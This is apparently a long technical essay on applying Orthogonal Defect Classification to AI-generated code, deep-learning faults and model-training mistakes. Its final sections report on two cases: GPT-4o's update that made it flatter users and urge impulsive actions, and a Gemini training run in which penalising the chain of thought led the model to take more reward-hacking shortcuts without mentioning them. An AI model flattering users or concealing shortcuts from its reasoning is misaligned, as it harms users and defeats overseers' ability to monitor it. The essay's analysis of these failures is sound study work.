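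All three methods produced usable faults in the same 37 functions. The number of faults that caused a visible failure was similar (19 for ProFIPy, 18 for DeepSeek-Coder and 22 for Qwen2.5-Coder), but the kinds of failure differed more. In 20 functions of Nova, the part of OpenStack that manages virtual machines, DeepSeek-Coder's faults crashed a service at start-up six times and Qwen2.5-Coder's five times, compared with once for ProFIPy's. ProFIPy's faults more often caused silent failures, in which OpenStack reported success but left something unusable (seven times, compared with two for DeepSeek-Coder and four for Qwen2.5-Coder).

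The counts are small, and validation did not check that each model had inserted only one fault, so some of the crashes may come from clumsier changes. Silent failures are harder for an operator to notice, so a team that relied only on faults the models inserted might test its error detection less thoroughly. The comparison also shows that defect types are limited for this purpose, because a type describes how someone would correct a fault, and two faults with the same correction can have very different effects on a running system.

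The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses the ODC types more directly. It tests whether language models can repair a program without rewriting it. Language models, including some of those tested, also wrote the bugs. For each bug, a script chooses a type at random, along with some candidate lines and an operation (adding, deleting or changing a line). A model then writes a bug to match, and the script keeps it only if the code now fails its tests. When no type is required, the models tend to write the same kind of bug repeatedly, usually a checking fault. The main set has 5,751 programs with one to four bugs each.

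The benchmark keeps the assignment, checking, algorithm, build/package/merge and timing/serialization types. It drops the function type because such faults need a design change, and the documentation type because documentation is not code. It puts faults in the use of external libraries under build/package/merge, although most would be interface defects under the 1992 list. It divides the five types into 23 kinds of bug, but one of these, variable shadowing (reusing a name so that it hides another variable), appears under both assignment and checking, so the types are no longer mutually exclusive. This overlap does little harm when the aim is variety, but it weakens any comparison between those two types.

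Most of the models tested repaired a markedly larger share of build/package/merge bugs than of other types. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which repaired roughly 70% of every type. The benchmark's creators suggest that models have seen more build/package/merge defects in training. Another possibility is that these bugs are easier to locate, because a call to a nonexistent function usually stops the program with a message naming the line, while a wrong formula only produces a wrong answer. In either case, the result concerns calls to libraries more than builds or version control, so it is not evidence about the 1992 type of the same name.

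### When the correction is a rewrite

The benchmark's main result matters more for ODC than its results by type. The benchmark scores each repair on whether the program passes its tests and on precision, the share of edited lines that were needed. A model that changes ten lines to fix two one-line bugs in a program has a precision of about 20%, apart from a small allowance for harmless extra edits. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76% of programs with a precision of 40%, despite instructions to change as little as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as often, with a precision of 72%. On a second set with longer bugs, the newer GPT-5.5 passed 84% with a precision of 61%.

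ODC assumes that the correction shows what was wrong. Suppose a booking system lacks a date check and a model repairs it by rewriting the whole search function. The new version works, but someone classifying the change would probably record an algorithm defect instead of a checking defect. In a sample of repairs that passed the tests but changed too much, 67% of the edits altered code that was already correct and 10% added unnecessary checks. Those unnecessary checks would inflate the count of checking defects even when the original defect was a wrong value.

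A team that lets models repair its code can protect its defect data by asking for the smallest change that works and classifying that change. Without an instruction to make minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points.

### Labelling bug reports automatically

Classifying old defects by hand takes time and people who know both ODC and the product, so researchers have tried to automate it. AutoODC, which Huang, Ng and colleagues presented in 2011, treats the task as text classification. Experts label a set of reports and mark the words that led them to each label, and the program learns from both. Its labels matched the experts' on 80.2% of reports from a social networking product. In 2020, Lopes and colleagues tested six machine-learning methods, ranging from nearest neighbours to recurrent neural networks, on bug reports. They found some ODC attributes hard to classify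 from the reports alone, although larger data sets would probably improve most of the results.

Both studies used methods much weaker than current language models, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. But any method still faces the problem that a bug report usually describes what the user saw, while the defect type depends on a fix that nobody has made yet. A program that reads only the report has to predict the fix. It would have better evidence if it also read the corrected code, as a programmer using ODC does.

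An accuracy score measures agreement with the human labels, so errors in those labels also limit what it can show. If experts have mislabelled 15 of 100 reports, a classifier that is right every time will score 85%. A classifier could score higher only by repeating some of the experts' mistakes, for example by learning to file every vague report under "function" as they did.

A classifier's measured accuracy can depend heavily on who labelled the defects. The people who labelled the Mozilla reports disagreed so much about reliability that a program that always answered "reliability" would score 56% against one of them and 19% against two others. Evaluations of classifiers should therefore report how well people agree on the same defects and what a program would score by always choosing the most common class. A fairer test would use labels from the programmers who fixed the defects.

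### Comparing human and AI-written code

The largest use of the defect types so far, in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), involves no bug reports or corrections. The study took 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C. For each one, three language models were given the function's description and its first line, which names the function and its parameters, and asked to write the rest. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and one from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C).

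They then ran static-analysis tools on all the code, using Pylint for Python, PMD for Java and Clang-Tidy for C. The researchers had assigned each of the tools' 834 rules to one of six ODC types. One person made the first assignment, two others reviewed it, and the three settled disagreements through discussion. Each warning was given the type of the rule that triggered it.

The table shows the share of functions with at least one warning.

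| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Java | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| C | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |

No single ranking of people and models holds across the languages. Qwen2.5-Coder had the highest share in Python and the lowest in Java. The types of warning differed more consistently:

- In Python, interface warnings made up more than 56% of the total for human code, while assignment warnings were the largest group for the models.
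- In Java, algorithm warnings made up 48% of the total for human code, mostly because of complicated control flow and inefficient loops. DeepSeek-Coder's warnings were mainly function/class/object (33%) and checking (31%).
- In C, interface warnings were between 34% and 48% of the total for every author, human or model.

The clearest pattern in the models' code was unused parameters. In C, this warning made up 8% of the total for human code, 12% for gpt-oss, 22% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 32% for DeepSeek-Coder. Improta and colleagues suggest that the models copy parameters from the prompt without using them in the function. The prompt dictated the parameters, so the models had to declare them. But the person who wrote the original function had usually used them, so an unused parameter may mean that the model left out part of the behaviour.

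These differences may not hold for current models. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks chosen because the older models had done badly on them. Its code produced 933 defect warnings, compared with 947 for the human versions, and the mix of defect types was similar. It still produced security warnings more often, on 30% of tasks compared with 23% for human code. The excess of unused parameters and empty class structures therefore seems to be a trait of particular models more than of AI-written code in general.

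### What a fixed mapping classifies

Once the mapping exists, anyone who runs the same tools on the same code gets the same types. Kappa between two such runs would be 1, well above any score that human raters achieved. But the runs agree because the mapping fixes every judgment in advance, so a questionable decision about one rule affects every warning that rule produces.

Improta and colleagues, for example, assigned Pylint's rule for unused parameters to assignment, but Clang-Tidy's rule for them to function/class/object. Leaving parameters unused therefore raises the assignment share in Python and the function share in C. Under the 1992 associations, a Python team would respond by inspecting its code more carefully and a C team by reconsidering its design. This inconsistency resembles disagreement between human raters, but it is built into the mapping, so repeating the analysis would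 not reveal it.

The mapping also classifies a warning, whereas ODC classifies a correction. Suppose a model writes a room-search function that accepts a maximum price but never uses it. Pylint reports an unused argument, which the mapping records as an assignment defect, but ODC could assign a different type depending on the repair. A programmer might add the missing price filter, which would make it an algorithm defect. If the hotel doesn't want a price limit, the programmer might instead remove the parameter and change every call to the function, which is closer to an interface defect.

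Many of the warnings would not lead to a correction. Nearly half of those on human-written Python code, 202,259 of 429,247, came from one rule against using parts of a program that their author had marked as internal. Improta and colleagues note that developers often do this on purpose. Chillarege defines a defect as a necessary change, so most of these warnings are probably not defects. Without this rule's warnings, the interface share for human-written Python code would fall from over half to about a fifth.

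That rule also affects whether human or GPT-3.5 Turbo code looks better. Human functions in Python averaged 12.8 lines and GPT-3.5 Turbo's averaged 6.8, so warnings per line are a fairer comparison than warnings per function. With the rule included, human code had about 12 warnings per 100 lines and GPT-3.5 Turbo's had about 10. Without it, human code had about 6 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's had about 9. The researchers argue that a rule's false alarms cancel out when they compare authors within one language, except when the rule interacts with an author's style. Here, that interaction is large enough to reverse the result.

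The tools can also barely detect some defect types. Pylint had only one rule for timing/serialization defects, compared with 118 for algorithm defects. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), found just 16 timing warnings in Python, all in GPT-3.5 Turbo's code, and attributed the low count mainly to Pylint's weakness at detecting such defects. A team can learn little from an almost empty class when its method was unlikely to detect that type of defect, as with the design reviewers who lacked experience of other products.

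Cotroneo and colleagues left out the trigger attribute because a tool had found every problem in the same way, and nobody had compiled or tested the generated functions in a real project. The study also had no design reviews or system tests to link the defect types to, so its distributions can't show which part of a development process needs attention. They can still help a team decide what to check in review, for example if they show that its model tends to ignore error codes.

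A project could obtain that information by applying ODC as it was originally used. Whenever someone corrected AI-written code, they would record the type of correction, how the defect surfaced, and which model wrote the code. If function defects kept appearing in system test, the team could check whether its prompts had left out requirements, much as the IBM teams checked their design documents. The counts would reflect the whole process of specifying, generating and reviewing code, including the work people still do.

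### Defects in the code and habits of the model

A defect in code written by a model is in the code, not in the model's weights. DeepSeek-Coder's C functions produced 17,010 warnings about calls whose return value the code never checked. A missing check in one of these functions is an ordinary checking defect that a person could also have written, and a programmer can fix it by adding the check. The fix does not change the model, which may leave out the same check when asked for a similar function.

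The 17,010 warnings are therefore a count of possible defects in the code, not of faults in the model. They may all come from one fault, or from several that produce the same omission. As with the bot detector that keeps flagging people who use screen readers, there is no single line to correct. Changing the prompt or rejecting unchecked calls might add the check to every new function without changing the model's weights.

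## Fault categories for deep learning software

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) observed in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* that a network can misbehave even when the code that builds it has no bugs, because someone chose unsuitable settings or unrepresentative examples. Training code should be the easiest part of machine learning to study with ODC, since programmers can find and correct its defects, but studying the code alone would miss these other faults. Suppose the hotel trains a network to predict which guests will cancel, but uses only summer bookings. The program runs as intended but makes poor predictions for January, which Humbatova and colleagues would count as a fault.

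### A taxonomy from repositories and interviews

Humbatova and colleagues derived their classes from actual faults because they thought the field was too young to start from a fixed list. They read 477 Stack Overflow discussions and 582 GitHub code changes and problem reports about the deep learning libraries TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch. Only 149 of these 1,059 items described a fault specific to deep learning. The researchers labelled these faults by root cause and grouped the labels into a hierarchy.

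They then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, who mentioned another 226 faults. The final taxonomy has 92 types of fault in five branches.

| Branch | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The kind of network, its layers and their properties | Too many layers for the task |
| Tensors and inputs | The shape, type or format of tensors (arrays of numbers) and other inputs | An array with its rows and columns swapped |
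| Training | Training data and its preparation, training settings, and testing of the trained network | Wrong labels on the examples |
| GPU usage | The use of graphics processors, which do most of the computation | A faulty transfer of data to the processor |
| API | Calls to the library's functions | A missing call |

The online sources and the interviews produced very different counts. Wrong tensor shapes came up 21 times online and five times in interviews. A shortage of training data came up 14 times in interviews but never online, and wrong labels came up 12 times in interviews and once online. A programmer can paste an error message about array shapes into a forum and get help, but other users can do little about a lack of data. Counts from repositories therefore partly reflect which problems people discuss there.

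To validate the taxonomy, Humbatova and colleagues surveyed 21 other developers about 15 categories. At least half of the developers had encountered 13 of them. Training data was the most widely encountered category (95% of developers), and missing, redundant or wrong layers was the least (24%). Seven developers described faults they thought the taxonomy lacked. The researchers fit three of these into the taxonomy and judged the other four to be general coding problems or effects of faults.

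The survey is good evidence that the categories cover the faults developers encounter. It does not test whether people would classify the same fault the same way, because nobody in the survey classified a fault. The taxonomy also does not associate categories with development stages, and a team could not infer the stages from the branch names. The "Training" branch, for example, includes incorrect labels, which someone may have introduced months before training began.

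### What later studies changed

Many newer networks use attention, a mechanism that determines how much weight each part of an input receives. *Why Attention Fails* (Jahan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examined 555 faults in such networks. About 28% fitted the existing deep-learning categories, 20% were ordinary programming faults and 52% fitted no existing taxonomy. The paper introduced seven categories for this last group, including faults in the mask that controls which parts of an input the network may use. None of the 384 faults sampled from older kinds of network belonged in the new categories. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) combines the new categories with five older ones to diagnose faults automatically.

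The 52% partly reflects how much detail the researchers wanted. In their main example, a network reuses stored results without updating the positions of new words. They agree that this fault belongs under "Model" in the 2019 taxonomy, but object that the label is too broad to help anyone fix it. A broad label is less of a problem for ODC. If a programmer forgets to divide attention scores by the required scaling factor, the fix would probably be classified as an algorithm defect, as would fixing a wrong formula for the price of a room. That label would not help the programmer find the line, but the team could still learn something about its process by counting such defects.

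Later work also cast doubt on the collections of faults that researchers use. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) audited five of them. Of the 305 faults they could assess, only 47 used realistic training data and matched the original report in code, correction and data. They tried to reproduce 90 faults, waiving the data conditions for tensor-shape faults, and reproduced 49.

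They also found that each reported bug combined 1.8 faults on average, and one combined 13. Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with three. A network meant to classify photographs of car crashes as minor, moderate or severe was right only about 32% of the time. It had one output instead of three, an unsuitable activation function (the formula that produces a layer's outputs) and an unsuitable loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). All three choices would have suited a task with two classes, so the programmer may have made a single mistake about the task. ODC would still count three defects if all three had to be changed.

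It can be hard to tell which changes in a correction were necessary. Jahangirova and colleagues describe a network for recognising handwritten digits that was right only 10% of the time. The programmer had rescaled the training labels instead of the test images, and correcting this raised accuracy to 95%. But the corrected version in one fault collection also changes two activation functions and the batch size (the number of examples processed before each weight update). *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) retained this case after checking the collection against its sources, and lists three types of fault for it. Classifying the collection's correction would therefore count the programmer's single mistake as several defects.

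### AIODC

*A Defect Classification Framework for AI-Based Software Systems (AIODC)* (Alannsary, 2025) adapts ODC directly. Alannsary argues that defects arise and spread differently in AI systems than in traditional software because AI systems depend on data, continue to learn and make decisions autonomously. Other researchers had already adapted ODC to websites, and Alannsary and Tian had adapted it to cloud services by adding defect types such as "isolation", because many customers share the same system.

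AIODC keeps the original attributes and makes three changes:

- A new attribute, "AI", has four values. "Data" covers problems with training or test data, "learning" covers faults in the training process, "thinking" covers faults in inference, logic or decisions, and "not related" covers everything else.
- A new severity level, "catastrophic", is meant for defects that could cause irreversible harm, such as a fatal misdiagnosis.
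- New impact areas, including trustworthiness, robustness and explainability, replace IBM's list.

Alannsary tested the framework on 42 Keras defects from defect4ML, a collection that Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues described in *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022). Two annotators classified the defects after two hours of training, and a third expert settled their disagreements.

| AI attribute | Defects | What was wrong |
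|---|---|---|
| Learning | 18 (43%) | Loss function (6), optimisation function (4), batch size (4), number of passes through the data (4) |
| Thinking | 14 (33%) | Network structure or architecture (7), layers (4), activation function (3) |
| Not related | 8 (19%) | Use of the library's functions (8) |
| Data | 2 (5%) | Tensor shape (1), missing preparation of the data (1) |

Alannsary concludes that learning defects were the most common and had the strongest link to high severity, while thinking defects mainly affected trustworthiness and accuracy. A team could use these findings to set priorities, for example by correcting thinking defects first in medical software and learning defects first where computing costs matter most. Alannsary acknowledges that the sample was small and came from one library, and recommends testing AIODC on larger samples and other libraries.

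### AIODC against the five tests

The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82. If this kappa is for the AI attribute and both annotators used its values in roughly the final proportions, chance agreement was one third and they agreed on 37 of the 42 defects. An approximate 95% confidence interval for kappa would then run from 0.67 to 0.97.

That interval assumes 42 independent judgments, but there may have been fewer. The 42 defects share only 17 descriptions, such as "suboptimal batch size", and every defect with the same description received the same AI value. If the annotators relied on these descriptions, they were mostly classifying 17 phrases. A harder test would give them the original reports and corrected code without the descriptions.

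The requirement that each defect fit one class is harder to meet because "learning" and "thinking" overlap. Jahangirova and colleagues describe a network that should have predicted both positive and negative numbers but returned zero whenever the right answer was negative, because its last layer used an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. A programmer can fix this by changing a line of training code and retraining the network. AIODC would classify the defect as thinking, although the function also runs during training and affects what the network learns.

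All 14 thinking defects concern the network's structure. None involves a wrong decision threshold, which is Alannsary's own example of a thinking defect. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the 2019 taxonomy to classify faults from the same collection and places those involving activation functions under "Model". "Model structure" would be a clearer name than "thinking" for the 14 defects, since it describes what the programmer changed.

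The digit recogniser shows how much a fault's classification depends on knowing the real correction. The actual mistake was in data preparation, but someone who classified the collection's version under AIODC would also record changes to activation functions as thinking defects and the change in batch size as a learning defect.

Every defect has a class in AIODC, partly because its "not related" class accepts any defect. *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems* (Nguyen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) divides development into nine stages, from setting requirements and collecting data to deployment and monitoring. AIODC has no obvious class for a misleading measure of performance, or for a failure to notice that a deployed network has become less accurate.

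The small number of data defects is weak evidence of how common they are, because Morovati and colleagues collected only bugs in program code. Both of AIODC's data defects therefore came from code that handles data, and wrong labels could not have appeared. In the survey by Humbatova and colleagues, training data was the most familiar category, and 61% of those who had encountered such faults called them critical. A team that expected AIODC's 5% share would probably be alarmed by an ordinary number of labelling errors.

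AIODC's rules give a wrong loss function as an example of a catastrophic defect, a wrong tensor shape as an example of a critical one, and too many or too few passes through the data as an example of a lesser one. Loss functions count as learning defects, so the rules partly create the link it found between learning defects and high severity. Testing that link would require one group of raters to classify the defects and another to judge how harmful they were, using reports that hid the type of defect.

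The ratings themselves are also doubtful. Nine of the 42 defects were rated catastrophic, although Alannsary describes Keras as a general tool that is not safety-critical. Alannsary gives the loss function this rating because it can make training diverge permanently, so that the network's error grows instead of shrinking. But a developer who notices this can change the function and start again, usually losing only computing time. The harm would be much greater if a hospital used the faulty network, but the harm then depends on where the defect surfaced as well as on its kind.

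The impact results have a similar problem, because the annotators followed a rubric that linked types of defect to quality characteristics. Even so, the classes differ less than Alannsary suggests. In the published mapping, 10 of the 14 thinking defects affect trustworthiness, but so do 10 of the 18 learning defects. The difference is larger for effectiveness, with four thinking defects and 12 learning defects affecting it.

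AIODC has not yet passed the last two tests, which are whether the distribution of defects varies with the process and whether it supports a decision. Alannsary's sample pools defects from different GitHub projects without comparing stages of development, so it cannot show whether the share of learning defects falls as a project matures. The case study also does not report the original defect types or triggers, which might have linked the defects to particular activities. Alannsary's suggestions for setting priorities are reasonable, but no team used the counts to make a decision.

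### Which parts of ODC transfer to training code

Defects in training code can still be classified by their correction, but the defect type may not point to the usual stage of development. Twenty of the 42 Keras defects concern the choice of a batch size, a number of passes, or a loss, optimisation or activation function. A programmer can usually correct these by changing one value or name, so many would probably be assignment defects under ODC. Because ODC associates that type with coding, the team would look for careless coding. But choosing a loss function means deciding what the network is trained to achieve, which is closer to design.

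The 1992 scheme can handle this if the team has a written design that specifies the network's outputs, loss function and measure of success. Changing the loss function would then require a formal design change, and the programmer would record a function defect. Without such a document, the assignment class would mix design decisions with typing errors. An extra attribute like Alannsary's could help separate them, provided its values describe what the programmer changed, as Bosch's list for specifications did.

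Training settings also make it hard to distinguish correcting a defect from improving a product. If the hotel's network predicts cancellations slightly better with a batch size of 64 than with the original 32, the original setting was not necessarily a defect. Teams routinely try many settings during training, and a team that tried 100 would record more "suboptimal" ones than a team that tried 10. To keep Chillarege's definition of a defect as a necessary change, a team could count a setting as a defect only if the network had missed a stated requirement and changing the setting reliably corrected the failure.

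Jahangirova and colleagues used a strict version of the second condition. They ran the faulty and corrected programs 20 times each, because training involves chance. When a fault affected performance, the worst corrected run had to be at least as good as the best faulty run, and the overall improvement had to be statistically significant. They tried to reproduce 29 faults from defect4ML. In nine cases the difference was not significant, and in two the "corrected" version did worse. Twenty runs would take too much computation for a large network, but a team could often repeat the comparison on a smaller one. It could also test each change separately, which would have shown that the digit recogniser needed only one change.

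Triggers transfer more easily because they do not depend on the correction. In the study of attention faults, 64% caused an obvious error, 22% silently produced wrong results or slowed the system, and 14% became apparent only after long use or in rare conditions. Many of the conditions that expose these faults resemble existing ODC triggers. A mismatch between array sizes may stop the first simple run, which fits the coverage trigger. A fault that appears only with very long inputs fits workload/stress, and one that depends on the type of processor fits hardware configuration.

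Silent faults may need a new trigger category, comparison with a reference. Engineers often split the training of a large network across many processors, and if the program combines their results incorrectly, it can finish normally but train the network incorrectly. *TTrace* (2025) describes a tool that compares intermediate results from such a run with those from a trusted version on one processor. The tool detected 14 silent bugs, three of them new, in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework. It has to allow for rounding, which makes the results differ slightly even without a bug.

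### What a stage association would need

Several studies already relate faults in machine-learning software to stages of the workflow. *Why do Machine Learning Notebooks Crash?* (Wang, Meijer and colleagues, 2024) analyses 746 crashes in notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. Of these crashes, 33% occurred during data preparation, 19% during training and 18% during evaluation or prediction. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) cross-tabulates ten root causes with nine steps in software that evaluates models. Of the issues caused by algorithmic errors, 43% concerned scoring individual answers and 11% concerned combining scores.

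These tables show which part of a program a fault affects. A stage association must also identify the development activity that introduced the fault. A scoring formula can be wrong from the first day of a project and go unnoticed for a year. A crash during training can come from a mistake in data preparation.

Repositories are also a poor source of data on the activity during which someone found a defect. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that existing labels such as "training" and "inference" were often incomplete or inaccurate. A team would get better data by recording the activity when it finds the defect.

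The table below sketches a possible set of associations for the hotel's cancellation network. They are hypotheses that a team would have to calibrate.

| What the correction changes | Activity it points to | Check that should expose it early |
|---|---|---|
| Labels or the choice of examples | Data collection and labelling | Review of a sample of the data |
| Code that prepares the data | Data preparation | Unit tests and inspection of a few prepared examples |
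| Number of outputs or the loss function | Network design | Comparison of the design with the task |
| Tensor shapes | Coding of the network | A short run on a few examples |
| Code that divides training among processors | Scaling up | Comparison with a run on one processor |
| Measure of success or choice of test data | Evaluation design | Independent review before training |

With such a table, the team could set expected distributions and look for departures from them. Tensor-shape defects should be common in the first short runs and rare in full-scale training. If they were still common in full-scale training, the team would check whether anyone had done the short runs. If most defects in data-preparation code surfaced only in the final evaluation, the team would check whether anyone had inspected the prepared examples.

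Machine-learning teams often return to earlier activities, such as collecting more data after a poor evaluation. Stage associations are still possible, since ODC's stages may overlap, but the team would have to record the version of the network along with the activity. Otherwise, it might mistake the start of a new cycle for a failure late in the old one.

The associations would also need to be tested against a known change in the process. An organisation with several similar projects could introduce a label review in half of them, chosen at random. If the association is right, label defects should surface earlier in those projects and make up a smaller share of the defects found in final evaluation. The total number of label defects recorded might still rise, because the reviews will find more wrong labels.

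Data defects would be the hardest to count reliably, because adding examples can also improve a network whose fault is in its structure or loss function. The team would therefore have to identify the wrong labels or the missing kind of example, such as the winter bookings, before recording a data defect.

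## Two training mistakes examined with the ODC questions

If adding examples can improve a network whose fault lies elsewhere, the correction is weak evidence of what was wrong, but ODC depends on it being strong evidence. Chillarege and colleagues wrote that the eventual correction implies the defect type, and argued that a programmer can do only a limited number of distinct things when fixing a defect. The types therefore assume that engineers can identify a change that removes the fault instead of working around it.

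Two mistakes in training language models test this assumption. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. In a small Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Five questions based on ODC apply to each case: what did engineers correct, what exposed the problem, which activity found it, what did it affect, and which stage does it point to? Neither company used ODC. The answers are an outside reading of published accounts, and a second rater might disagree with some of them.

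### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. The model first learns from examples of good responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights shape the finished model's behaviour.

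The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

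Several checks missed this. Automated evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off but did not explicitly flag flattery. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from the trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

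OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The flattery counts as a defect under Chillarege's definition because the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of intended behaviour, explicitly discouraged it, which made a change necessary. It is harder to say what the engineers corrected. The new system prompt reduced the harm but did not change the weights. The rollback removed the new behaviour by restoring an earlier set of weights, which undid the whole update without showing which of the altered weights had produced the flattery or what was wrong with them. Cloudflare's engineers also ended their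 outage by restoring an earlier file, but they could then identify the fault as a query that lacked a filter.

OpenAI had released the version it meant to release, so the rollback does not belong under build/package/merge, the type for mistakes in version control. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier account, lists further remedies: refining the training techniques, refining the system prompts and building more guardrails. It does not identify a fault in any of these three areas.

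The activity that found the problem was monitoring after release, although expert testers had felt uneasy about the model beforehand. If their unease counts as a defect report, testing worked and the release decision failed; otherwise, the tests had a gap. OpenAI addressed both possibilities by adding evaluations of flattery and committing to block launches on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good.

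The trigger is the condition that lets a defect surface. Users in the trial had probably received flattering answers already, but their approval counted in the model's favour, so the condition that produced the failure was different from the one that led someone to recognise it. The failure seems to have required no unusual load or configuration, which suggests the trigger "normal mode". Chillarege and Bassin treat that trigger as a sign that an earlier activity should have found the defect, and OpenAI reached much the same conclusion. A more specific trigger might be a request for deeply personal advice. OpenAI said that such requests had become much more common within a year and had not been a primary focus.

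The effects OpenAI mentions are risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. The IBM impact list that Chillarege and colleagues cite covers capability, usability, performance, reliability, installability, maintainability and documentation. None of these is a good fit for a product that people enjoy using and that may harm them. The "trustworthiness" category in AIODC is closer.

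The stage is probably the one in which engineers combined the changes. Testing each change separately resembles unit testing, and evaluating the combined model resembles integration testing, where software teams expect to find parts that work alone but not together. If so, OpenAI needed a better test of the combined model. However, OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part", which is closer to an answer to "where injected?" than to a measurement.

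### Why several corrections can work

Suppose the hotel trains a chatbot to advise its guests, and one guest plans to walk a mountain path in a storm. A frank reply advises against the walk, while a flattering one praises the guest's courage. The main reward signal gives the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering reply 0.5. Engineers then add two signals, one from thumbs-up ratings and one from how often guests return to the chatbot. Both new signals give the frank reply 0.4 and the flattering reply 0.9.

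If the engineers add only one new signal and give it 20% of the total weight, the frank reply wins:

frank: (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.72

flattering: (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.58

Each signal would pass if tested separately. When they are combined, the main signal has only 60% of the weight, and the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.64. The table lists four ways to correct this, with the ODC type a programmer might record for each.

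| Correction | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Possible defect type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove either new signal, with a formal design change | 0.72 | 0.58 | Function |
| Reduce each new signal's weight from 20% to 15% | 0.68 | 0.62 | Assignment |
| Rewrite the main signal so that it gives flattery 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.54 | Algorithm |
| Reject flattering replies before scoring | 0.64 | No score | Checking |

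Each of the four corrections would work on its own, so testing them would not show which one is right. An engineer might reduce the weights because that takes a minute, and the team would then record an assignment defect and look for careless coding. Another engineer with the same chatbot might choose a different correction, record a function defect and call for a design review. They would disagree even if both applied the definitions perfectly, because the class depends on the correction each chose.

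A defect in ordinary software can also have more than one possible repair, as with the room search that ignored its maximum price. The requirements usually determine which repair is right, since the hotel either wants a price limit or doesn't. But a requirement that the chatbot must not flatter guests is compatible with all four corrections in the table.

A remedy can also be mistaken for evidence of the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted what appeared to be the updated model's system prompt and compared it with the prompt in use after the rollback. The two prompts differed in ways that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt on the Sunday night to reduce the flattery, so the prompts would have differed even if the original had been harmless. To test whether the prompt caused the flattery, someone would have to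 run the old model with the new prompt and the new model with the old one.

### A penalty applied to written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before answering. Developers can read it to look for signs of reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that scores well without doing the task as intended. For example, a model might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

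*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

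If the solutions' features track the number of shortcuts, these figures give a rough count per 100 shortcuts at the start of training.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Taken without mention | 11 | 46 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |

Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% must therefore refer to the model's vocabulary, not the number of shortcuts it discussed. If the number discussed had fallen by 61%, to about 35, a silent share of 36.4% would imply only 54 shortcuts in total. A team that tracked only the vocabulary would have thought the penalty was a great success, much as OpenAI's trial made a flattering model look like an improvement.

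This mistake has a definite correction, which is to keep the reasoning out of what the penalty applies to. Google's comparison with a similar run supports this: when the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. The comparison covers only two runs, and training involves chance, but it tests the suspected cause more directly than anything OpenAI published about GPT-4o.

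The defect type depends on details of the code. It would be interface if one program sent the scoring program the whole response instead of only the final answer, and assignment if a setting that hides the reasoning had the wrong value. In either case, a programmer who made the repair could choose a type in the ordinary way, and the defect would point to the stage in which the team implemented the reward.

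The condition that exposed the harm was a comparison of what the model did with what it wrote, much as comparison with a reference exposes silent faults in training code. The activity was an analysis of an existing run, which measured the harm. Someone may have noticed the misplaced penalty earlier and in another way, so a team should record the two discoveries separately. The effect was on oversight, because developers who relied on the model's reasoning would have missed more of the shortcuts.

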